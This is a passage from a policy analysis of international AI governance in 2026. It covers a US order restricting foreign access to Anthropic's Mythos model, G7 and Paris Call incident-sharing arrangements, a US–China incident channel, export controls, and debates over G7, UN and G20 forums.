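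Some of the users abroad were doing security work. Before the order, Anthropic had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos to scan their own systems for weaknesses. They included healthcare, communications, power and water organisations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report. The EU was still asking for access so that it could study what the model meant for its own security.

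None of the four forums' texts required the United States to consult its allies before the order or gave those allies a way to appeal it. The models became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

### What the G7 leaders agreed at Évian

The G7 summit at Évian opened on 15 June, three days after the order. The leaders dealt with frontier AI in one paragraph of their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI with regulators, financial institutions and technology companies. They also asked the G7 cyber expert group to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more within existing G7 groups.

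The leaders did not mention access to American models or the order to Anthropic in the statement. They called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but that passage was about energy and other commodities.

The statement gives no details of the trusted partner scheme, under which states or companies would get access to restricted American models on agreed conditions. Three diplomats described the idea anonymously to Reuters. One said several delegations had raised wider access with the Americans, mainly with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, around the opening dinner. With that access, partners could strengthen their defences against rivals such as China.

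Reports conflicted on whether Washington was interested in giving G7 allies access to Anthropic's most advanced model. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026) relayed a report on 16 June that it would refuse. A White House official told Reuters only that the administration was keeping communication with its allies open and was still working on its security concerns about the model.

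On 17 June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working lunch. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, while Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum for testing. This account, from *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026), also relies on unnamed sources. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

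France also invited at least one AI company head from every other G7 country. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) takes this as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States. That may be so, but France may also have wanted a balanced guest list.

After the summit Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said he expected progress on access within weeks. The two models became available again in that time, which gave governments less reason to hurry. Neither the US government nor the G7 appears to have published a list of trusted partners, any conditions for joining or a decision to drop the idea.

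The US government could still issue a similar order at any time, and allies would have no more protection than they had in June. In September the White House asked companies to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. It soon dropped the request, but the episode suggests that the June order was not a one-off.

### The American case for restricting access

The AI model Mythos is as useful to a gang trying to rob a bank as to the bank's security team. If an attacker uses it to find ten serious flaws over a weekend, they will still know about those flaws after the model is withdrawn on Monday. A government that waits for proof of misuse may therefore act too late.

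Foreign users are also harder for the US government to police. American investigators can subpoena a suspicious customer in Ohio, but they need the Italian government's help with one in Milan. A hostile intelligence service might set up a front company in an allied country, or break into a real company and use its account, and each additional customer gives it another possible target. It could also collect a model's answers in bulk and use them to train its own model, a technique called distillation.

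The US government also answers to Americans first. If a foreign customer used an American model to shut down American hospitals, voters would want to know why the government had allowed the sale.

These are good reasons to control who uses such a model and to be able to shut it off quickly, but weaker reasons for a ban based on nationality. A British hospital's security staff are probably less dangerous than an American criminal, yet the order covered the hospital staff and not the criminal. Allies also can't judge whether a narrower measure would have worked, because the government didn't explain its concern publicly. It may have had a sound reason, since describing a weakness in the model's safeguards could have helped people exploit it, but the government could have briefed allies in private.

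### The allied case for assured access

If an American power company can use the best model to find flaws in its software and a Japanese company with the same software cannot, the Japanese company becomes the easier target, and the damage could spread back to the United States. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made this point about finance at the Évian lunch. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), she argued that European access to the best models was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are interconnected. She also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, so she was not asking for unlimited access.

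Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in cyber ability, so restricting access to a closed model keeps that ability from attackers only temporarily. If allied defenders can't use the model either, they lose that time to prepare.

Allies also need to be able to plan, because a water company that builds its security checks around a model cannot easily replace it at short notice. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that losing access to advanced models could leave other countries in "an extremely vulnerable position". Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said in Dublin on the way to the summit that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", and concluded from the Anthropic case that Canada needed to "build out and diversify".

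Several allies have started to do so:

- Canada announced a plan in June to help middle powers and like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies.
- The European Commission wants to build AI "gigafactories" and has proposed laws to support European cloud, chip and AI firms.
- France and Japan agreed in April to encourage more diverse models and stronger AI supply chains, as Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) records.
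- France and Germany announced closer cooperation on AI security and development in July, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026).

Domestic capacity is expensive and slow to build. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026) reports that Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, acknowledged at Évian that Europe needs to catch up. Critics think it is years behind. Domestic capacity also brings less independence than it seems to, because the most advanced AI chips are mostly American designs. A European developer could escape US controls on models and still remain subject to US controls on chips.

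If France succeeded in building a model as capable as Mythos, it would have to decide, like the United States, whether a bank in Warsaw or a hospital in Chicago could use it, and what to do if someone found a way around its safeguards.

A domestic model is probably most useful as a fallback. It can handle everyday work if the American models become unavailable, even if it misses some of the flaws they would find.

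The American and allied positions are closer than the dispute in June suggested. Washington wants to know who is using a dangerous model and to be able to stop them. Allies want notice, reasons and continued service for organisations that have done nothing wrong. A trusted partner scheme could meet both sides' needs by vetting hospitals, power companies and government agencies in advance and logging how they use the model. Washington could then suspend one careless user without cutting off a whole country. In an emergency it could still suspend everyone, but it would have to explain why to allied governments within a day or two.

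### Which part of the G7 would pass on a warning

A warning about a dangerous model could travel through any of four existing G7 groups:

- the digital and technology working group
- the cybersecurity working group, made up of national cyber agencies
- the cyber expert group, which consists of specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities
- the Ise-Shima cyber group, which belonged to the foreign ministers' track in 2026

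At Évian, the leaders asked the G7 Cyber Expert Group to share more information. This makes sense for banks, which were an early worry with Mythos, but flaws in power-station software are mostly outside the group's remit. The leaders also qualified the request with "as appropriate" and set no deadline. The group had already been studying the subject, and its statement on AI encouraged governments to monitor developments, work with companies and universities, and deal with new risks early (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025).

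The cybersecurity working group is better suited to warnings about infrastructure because its members already handle attacks on it. According to the French cyber agency, ANSSI (2026), they met on 27 May and reaffirmed their commitment to coordinate on fast-changing threats and new technologies. One of the group's priorities under the French presidency was a shared understanding of the cyber risks to and from advanced AI.

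Cyber agencies have also produced some of the most practical joint texts on AI, mostly outside the G7. In November 2023, a few weeks after Bletchley, the British and American agencies published guidelines for secure AI development with counterparts from 16 other countries, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Nigeria. The guidelines cover security from design to maintenance and recommend that developers plan for incidents and share the lessons. In April 2024 the Five Eyes agencies published guidance, including advice on protecting model weights, for organisations that run AI systems built by others.

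Engineers can apply this guidance without further diplomatic agreement. It is meant to prevent incidents, but it does not commit any agency to telling another when one happens.

### The digital ministers' meeting of 20 October

The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 to discuss the security of frontier AI. France, as chair, then issued a statement, which *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes in detail.

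France listed two sources of risk: malicious use of models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and unintended model behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The ministers had left loss of control out of their joint declaration in May, and it reappeared five months later only in a chair's statement.

France concluded that G7 members need to coordinate how they identify risks and incidents and share information about them. It suggested building on the institute network, international standards bodies, the OECD and the Hiroshima reporting framework. Companies would take part voluntarily.

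The ministers also considered ways to connect the G7's separate groups. One option was a dedicated high-level group to coordinate them if a serious problem with a frontier model developed quickly and affected several fields at once. For example, a model that could attack banks and power grids would concern financial authorities, cyber agencies and foreign ministries.

The ministers did not decide to create the group, but it would be a sensible addition because officials in a crisis should not have to work out which of four groups to call. It would need named people who could be reached at night, a secure way for them to talk to each other, and a link to allies outside the G7. South Korea, for example, took part in the October meeting only for the discussion of child safety, along with Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya.

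### Canada's technology stability board

Canada has suggested a more ambitious step, an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had discussed the board with G7 counterparts that day. He had also spoken to other G20 countries about AI safety. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Carney had compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board.

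The comparison helps show what Canada might have in mind. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. The board has a small permanent staff and brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It reviews whether members have carried out the standards they agreed, but cannot force them to. Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018.

A similar board would give the G7 a permanent AI staff. But testing unreleased models is quite different from reviewing bank regulation. A testing board would need access to the models, which developers and the US government might refuse, and it would compete with national institutes for scarce staff.

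Canada would also have to decide whether to include China, which belongs to the Financial Stability Board. A version for allies alone could begin with reviews of how members handle incidents and leave testing to the institutes.

### The Paris Call

France tried again on 9 November with a wider group. Macron hosted talks with about 50 participants in Paris and online, then announced that they had backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The talks resulted in a text called the Paris Call.

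The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Seven of these nine countries have a defence treaty with the United States.

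Neither the United States nor China signed. Germany and Italy were also missing from both lists, although the German company Black Forest Labs and the Italian company Domyn signed. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI also signed, but Google and Meta did not. The call therefore covers some of the most important developers but not the US government, which can order them to withdraw a model.

The signatories drew on the G7's Hiroshima work, the Seoul commitments and the Security Council's September meeting on AI. In bold type, they declare themselves "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the details are more cautious. They "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious ones and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

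Developers made a firmer promise to have ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised secure channels for employees who want to report systemic risks. Both could help with warnings, since staff are often the first to know something has gone wrong.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considered the call too weak. That criticism is fair, because the signatories set no deadline and did not define a serious incident. But the call does cover cases where people lose control of an AI system, as well as early signs of serious harm, so companies can't argue that it covers only attacks that have already done damage.

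G7 foreign ministers met in the same city on 9 and 10 November and agreed a declaration. The ministers warned that states and other malicious actors could use frontier models for cyberattacks, crime and weapons, including nuclear ones. They promised to continue discussions through the Hiroshima AI Process and other channels, according to 日本時事新聞's *G7外相がパリで共同宣言 中国の対ロ支援を非難、台湾東方の活動に懸念 拉致の即時解決も要求* (2026). Within two days, the United States had joined this declaration but stayed out of the other text, which promised early warnings.

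### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a bilateral channel for exchanging information about AI incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials from the two countries had discussed early warnings of potential threats before the visit.

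The United States and China issued parallel statements on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that they did not sign a formal agreement. The White House statement refers to "SI incidents", where "SI" is short for "super intelligence", and the Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents". Neither defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details.

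Washington arranged this crisis line with a rival in the same month that it tried to delay British testing, but the two decisions serve different purposes. Rivals need such a line because they trust each other so little. If a runaway AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid from American servers, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. American and British officials already have many other ways to reach each other.

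Allies would benefit from avoiding such a crisis, but they have no right to know what is said through the channel. If Washington and Beijing were discussing an incident that affected Japan, Japan could learn about it later than either of them. The United States could reduce that risk by promising to brief allies whenever either side uses the channel to discuss an incident that might affect them.

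### Who has to warn whom

| Arrangement | Who would tell whom | How fast | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Évian leaders' statement | G7 financial authorities tell each other | No deadline | None |
| October chair's statement | G7 governments tell each other | No deadline | None |
| Paris Call | Companies and governments tell each other | "Timely" | Voluntary |
| US–China channel | Washington and Beijing tell each other | No published deadline | None published |
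| California and New York laws | Developers tell state officials | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Legal duty |
| EU's NIS 2 directive | Operators of essential services tell national authorities, which tell other affected EU states | First warning within 24 hours, then "without undue delay" | Legal duty |

None of the texts from the G7 or the Paris meeting commits a government to warn another by a set deadline. The legal duties in the table come from US states and the EU.

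NIS 2, a 2022 EU cybersecurity law, comes closest to requiring countries to warn their allies, because many EU countries also belong to NATO. If hackers shut down a German hospital and the attack affects France, German authorities have to tell the French. But the hospital reports the attack as its victim and may not know that the hackers used an AI model. The law also doesn't require Germany to warn Japan or the United States.

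Governments have accepted stronger duties before. Within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, they adopted a treaty requiring a country to notify others at once of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined. AI incidents are harder to define, and other countries may be unable to detect a secret one the way they can detect radiation. Even so, allies could start with the cases that are easiest to recognise, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights or an AI agent that breaks into systems in another country. A 24-hour limit for a first warning would be reasonable, since hospitals and power companies in the EU already work to that limit.

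### Why governments settle export controls elsewhere

Export controls are national laws, and a company that breaks them can face fines or prosecution. No UN resolution or G7 declaration on AI can impose those penalties, so governments that coordinate their controls do so directly with the few other countries that make the same goods.

Chips are the clearest example of allied export controls. Factories that make advanced chips depend on machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Washington acted alone when it restricted sales to China in October 2022, then reached an unpublished understanding with the other two governments in January 2023. Japanese controls on 23 kinds of equipment took effect that July, and new Dutch controls followed in September. Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stock up on equipment.

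Each of the four AI forums would have been a poor place to negotiate that deal. China and Russia are in the UN, and the hosts of the AI summits invited China. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is in the G7, and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not in the UN either. The talks also involved commercial secrets and large losses for a few companies, and governments are unlikely to settle such matters in a public declaration.

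Even the Wassenaar Arrangement, the usual forum for export controls, has trouble with this subject. Founded in 1996, it maintains lists of weapons and dual-use goods that its 42 members agree to control. It works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block additions aimed at itself or its friends.

The G7 discusses the subject in general terms. At Évian, its leaders promised further exchanges on supply chains for critical technologies and on "the risk of technology leakage", but they did not agree on a list of goods or countries.

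American export controls can apply to allies too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on the export of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. It gave 18 allies and partners, including the other six G7 members and Taiwan, the easiest access to chips. Poland, a NATO member, and Singapore, which had signed the Seoul Declaration, were not on the list. In May 2025, just before most of the rule's provisions were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule. The Trump administration's order to Anthropic a year later went further than the Biden rule in one respect, because it also covered people who used a model over the internet without holding its weights.

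An ally can also suffer when Washington loosens its rules. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. A Dutch or Japanese company that had given up sales of chipmaking machines at Washington's request could reasonably doubt that it had gained anything.

An American rule from September 2024 offers a better pattern. It placed new controls on some quantum computers and chipmaking tools, but let exporters ship many of them without an individual licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Allies got easier trade in return for keeping these goods from the same adversaries.

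The United States could treat access to frontier models in a similar way. A country that met an agreed standard for vetting users, punishing misuse and reporting the theft of model weights would keep its access unless Washington could point to a specific failure. Allies could draft the standard in the G7 and invite South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands to help. Each government would then have to put it into national law.

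## Whether several overlapping forums serve allies better than one

An allied government that wants a common standard for access to frontier models could propose it in the G7, at the next AI summit or at the UN. Nobody has the authority to decide which forum should handle it, or which text prevails if two conflict. Political scientists call this arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject with none ranking above the others.

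### Regime complexes, forum shopping and clubs

Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), a study of who owns seeds and the genes in them. By the 1990s a UN food agency, a biodiversity treaty and the world trade system all had different rules on this. Countries rich in wild plants preferred the biodiversity treaty, which recognised their rights over those plants, while countries with large seed companies preferred the trade rules, which protected patents. Taking an issue to the most favourable forum in this way is called forum shopping.

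Governments also pursue their aims on AI in the setting where they are more likely to get their way. China got the General Assembly to call for a "non-discriminatory business environment", while the United States settled its chip controls privately with Japan and the Netherlands.

Robert Keohane and Victor were more positive about such arrangements in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They argued that a loose set of institutions can suit issues where states' interests differ widely, because governments can change one part without renegotiating the rest. But they warned that the parts may conflict or leave gaps, so people should judge each regime complex on how well it works.

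Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied this debate to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They thought a single body would have more political weight and would spare small countries from having to follow many separate meetings, but that it would be slow to set up and hard to fix if governments designed it badly. It might also have to choose between broad membership and demanding rules. They concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than none. Huw Roberts and colleagues, in *Global AI governance* (2024), considered a powerful new institution unrealistic while states compete over AI, and recommended strengthening existing ones.

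The G7 is a club, meaning a small group that sets its own entry terms. *Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, explains that voluntary groups often struggle because a country that stays out of a climate agreement still benefits from other countries' emissions cuts. In Nordhaus's model, even a modest tariff on outsiders' exports was enough to get many of them to join. An AI club would probably also need to offer its members something that outsiders can't get.

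### The case for putting allies first

Some people think allies should settle AI security among themselves, in the G7 or a similar group, and let other countries follow. They argue that allies see the same threats, hold the key technology and can agree faster, and that the rules they set will spread.

Allies largely agree about misuse, as the G7 foreign ministers' declaration of November 2026 shows. They agree less about loss of control. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has made it a priority, but the G7 digital ministers left it out of their joint declaration in May. Supporters of an allies-first approach can reply that NATO members have never agreed on every threat either, and that joint work on hacking and biological weapons would be worthwhile by itself. That seems right, but allies worried about loss of control would still need another forum to work on it.

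The premise about technology is true of the United States but less true of its allies, as they learned when Washington cut off access to two models in June. Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models, which are only some months behind the best closed American ones. Once a company has downloaded such a model, no G7 government can withdraw it or add safeguards to it.

American restrictions may also encourage people to use Chinese models. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion in which participants said several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable, and some were using both. As more customers switch, allied rules will cover less of the market.

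A lead of a few months still helps defenders, provided that allied hospitals and banks can use the better model during that time.

The G7 has been faster than the UN. It published a code of conduct five months after launching the Hiroshima AI Process, while the UN's scientific panel issued its first report 22 months after the UN's advisers recommended creating the panel. But the trusted partner scheme has yet to appear, so G7 members seem to move quickly mainly when Washington wants an agreement.

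### Whether G7 members keep their promises

A quick agreement is of little use if governments don't keep it. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has checked every year since 1996 whether members do what they agreed. Its analysts select promises from the summit texts and give each member +1 for keeping a promise, 0 for partly keeping it and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. They also convert the scores to percentages, so 0 becomes 50%.

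The results for AI look impressive. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports average compliance of 92% since 2018, compared with 78% for all subjects since the G7 began. He concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. But the average covers only four promises:

| Summit | What leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote training for new jobs and for workers at risk of being left behind | 75% |
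| Biarritz, 2019 | Share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | Rally partners around a human-centred approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% |

None of these promises required a government to do anything difficult for security. To keep the Hiroshima promise, for instance, governments only had to start a discussion. In 2024 the leaders also promised closer coordination between their AI institutes. That matters much more to allied security, but Kirton gives no score for it.

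The figures for the 2025 summit have a similar gap. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covers 20 of the leaders' 148 promises and finds average compliance of 80%. The six digital promises average about 91%, but they cover subjects such as AI for small businesses, investment in quantum technology and protecting data against quantum computers, not the safety of frontier models. Kirton counts only eight of the 47 promises in that summit's AI statement as recognising any risk, compared with 21 of 24 in 2018.

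The United States scored 73% overall in 2025, level with France and ahead of Japan, so the Trump administration does not ignore G7 promises in general. But it received the lowest possible score on both promises about regional security, one on peace in the Middle East and the other on pressure on Russia. An ally that wants to rely on American promises about AI security should probably give those two results more weight than a high score for quantum investment.

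The record over a longer period is worse. Scott, in *G7 France*, puts average compliance at 74% for 22 digital promises, with Britain highest at 90% and Italy lowest at 51%. The scores for individual members average nearly 77%, not 74%, so these figures are best treated as approximate. They also cover a small share of the 332 promises on digital subjects counted in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*.

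The scoring method also makes the results hard to apply to security. According to the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), analysts may favour promises that governments can keep within a year and for which reliable information is available. They do not require "strict causality", so a government can score well for something it would have done anyway. If they find no evidence of action, they give a score of −1. If Britain promised to warn Japan about dangerous models and did so through a secret channel, the analysts might find no public trace of the warning and mark Britain as having failed.

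The scores are still useful as a minimum test, because if members had ignored even the easy promises, there would be little point in asking for harder ones.

### Whether other countries follow allied rules

The Paris Call offers some support for the idea that rules can spread from a small group. It began with six governments, and two weeks later Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Macron also argued that companies should have to agree to its principles to gain market access. That requirement would give the call some of the commercial pressure that Nordhaus thought clubs need, especially if the whole EU adopted it.

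Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries build their own AI, not as an exclusive club. Countries that dislike the G7's terms may therefore have an alternative.

The Shanghai organisation may not be much of a rival yet. Tanner and colleagues report that no Western countries and few African ones signed, and that participants in their discussion thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. A month earlier, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on AI opportunities at a meeting of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative.

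China's open-weight models probably matter more than its new organisation. A ministry in a developing country can download one without joining anything, so it has less reason to accept a G7 standard. The United States could make allied rules more attractive by guaranteeing access to its best models in return. Tanner and colleagues say that many members of Pax Silica already want that reassurance.

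### The case for putting the UN first

Others argue that governments should settle the main rules at the UN, because AI's risks cross borders and states outside the clubs can supply or misuse the technology. They also think people will accept rules as legitimate only if every country has had a chance to shape them.

The risks of AI cross borders, but reducing them doesn't necessarily require agreement among 193 governments. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has warned that the ability to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore deal with much of the danger, at least for now. Supporters of a UN approach reasonably reply that this concentration may not last. Open-weight models let many more people use powerful AI, and a criminal group can run one on servers almost anywhere.

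UN rules seem unlikely to stop a government that wants to misuse AI. North Korea, for example, joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later left it to build a bomb. But most countries outside the smaller forums are not hostile. They are more likely to lack the staff to notice that criminals are using their data centres, and a UN programme could help with training and equipment.

Those countries are also customers with their own security concerns. When asked at a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank there, and that her government should be able to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She wanted that power to be "a condition of the sale".

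Barbados could write that condition into a contract without any UN treaty, but a large AI company could lose a customer with fewer than 300,000 people without much harm. If many small countries agreed on the same terms at the UN, the company would have more reason to accept them. Allied governments would benefit too, since attackers could use a hacked bank in Barbados to attack banks elsewhere.

The UN has a clear advantage over the G7 in legitimacy. Bitter notes that the arrangement that emerged at Évian excludes China altogether, so its own claim to universal legitimacy remains unresolved. But even a rule with broad support can achieve little if the country where most frontier developers are based rejects it.

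### The American rejection of UN-led governance

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected centralised international control of AI, as Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* reports.

The American position was less absolute than that phrase suggests. *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, from Digital Watch, reports that a day earlier President Trump had proposed an AI system to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and said that the UN could play a "constructive" role. American diplomats later said they supported cooperation with "like-minded nations". Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, thought people had misread Washington's scepticism and saw room for American leadership at the UN.

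Gill's interpretation now looks optimistic, given the American vote against the Scientific Panel's members and Kratsios's later speeches. But the United States endorsed the voluntary declaration in New Delhi, so the administration seems willing to discuss AI with other countries as long as nobody else gets authority over American companies.

Other governments could write rules without the United States and hope that it follows them later. The United States has never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it treats much of the text as customary law. This approach is less promising for AI. Countries could apply the law of the sea to their own ships while they waited for the United States, but a treaty on frontier models that did not cover American developers would miss most of the companies it was meant for.

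### The case for dividing the work

Under a division of labour, allies would handle security cooperation among themselves, the AI summits would host dialogue with rivals, and the UN would set a few basic rules for every country, such as a shared definition of an AI incident. This approach works only if different tasks need different groups, rivals attend the meetings meant for them, and the groups pass work to one another.

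Good evidence suggests that the tasks need different groups of countries. Allies should not share secrets in a forum that includes Russia, while crisis talks need to include China. A single forum could create a separate committee for each task, but this would divide governments in much the same way as separate forums do.

The summits have worked less well for dialogue with rivals. In 2024, Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* described regular meetings and a network of institutes as a promising way to keep up with fast-moving technology. It also said the summits' success would depend on staying focused on safety. The Paris and New Delhi summits did not keep that focus. China did not join the Seoul agreement, perhaps because it saw the process as too Western, and has since arranged a separate incident channel with the United States.

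That is not necessarily a reason to abandon the division. Rivals need somewhere to talk that does not depend on access to allied secrets. They can use a bilateral channel or the G20, which includes China, India and Russia as well as every G7 member.

Passing work between groups is the weakest part of the plan, as the dropped work on risk thresholds showed. The consequences could be more serious in an emergency. Suppose a criminal gang removes the safeguards from a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack hospitals in Japan and Kenya:

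- Cyber agencies in allied countries could trace the attack and send Japan instructions for repairing its systems.
- Chinese officials could ask the developer how the gang removed the safeguards, but Japan is not part of the channel between Washington and Beijing.
- Kenya belongs to the institute network, but that network has no emergency warning system. UN help with repairs might arrive only after the hospitals had been offline for weeks.

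Each group would have part of the answer, and each might assume that another had told Kenya. A single body could avoid this by giving one office responsibility for the whole incident. Supporters of several forums could answer that allies can fix this without a new organisation, by naming one agency in advance to contact affected countries outside the alliance.

One participant in the discussion described by Tanner and colleagues suggested that the UN could coordinate existing institutions rather than create new frameworks. Washington would be unlikely to accept UN coordination on security. The UN could take on the more modest job of keeping a public list of which forum has taken on which task and when it is due. This would also help small countries, which bear much of the burden of so many meetings because they can't send experts to all of them.

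Dividing the work suits allies best of the three approaches, because they can start joint security work without waiting for a global agreement and can still talk to China. But the current arrangement falls well short of this, because governments have mostly added meetings without deciding how to connect them.

### The Secretary-General's call for a global framework

Guterres proposed a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework on 23 November 2026, at the end of the special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. According to allAfrica, the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need it to put these into practice.

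Reports differ on how much Guterres expected governments to do. In the UN's account, he asked them to "begin discussions". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop the framework within a year, and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gives the same deadline in its headline. Governments could realistically begin discussions within a year, but finishing the framework in that time would be much harder, since they took 11 months just to settle the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue after their leaders had agreed to create them.

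The proposal fits the UN-first position. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to build cooperation, including "common baselines" for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for this cooperation. The obvious place to start is the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027.

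Allies could support parts of the framework without giving up their own arrangements. Common testing methods would help them understand results from countries outside the institute network. Negotiators are much less likely to keep independent oversight if it would give a UN body authority over American companies.

### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

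- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham has also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026.

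The compact fits best with dividing the work among forums. Rivals could use it to agree on basic safety rules while allies kept their secret test results to themselves. The G20 has far fewer members than the UN, but they include the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both on board.

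Washington will be difficult to persuade. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a White House official as saying that the US would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. In September, the G20's technology ministers agreed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. The text from the US Department of Commerce calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing them, while allowing for international discussions. The US commerce secretary said all 20 members accepted the ministers' statement, according to *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (IANS, 2026).

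Britain could work within those principles. None of the four guardrails obviously requires a new international body. Each government could make its own developers report incidents and let its own institute check their work. The G20 would agree only on what counts as an incident and how quickly to report one. That would be weaker than international inspection, but the United States would find it easier to accept.

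Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. China may doubt that, because Britain is an American ally whose institute depends on American companies for early access to their models. But the institute's experience gives British officials practical knowledge that few other G20 hosts would have.

If the compact leads to faster incident reports, allies could tell the whole G20 that an AI agent had broken into a bank and was still active, while sharing the technical details only with the software's maker and trusted governments.
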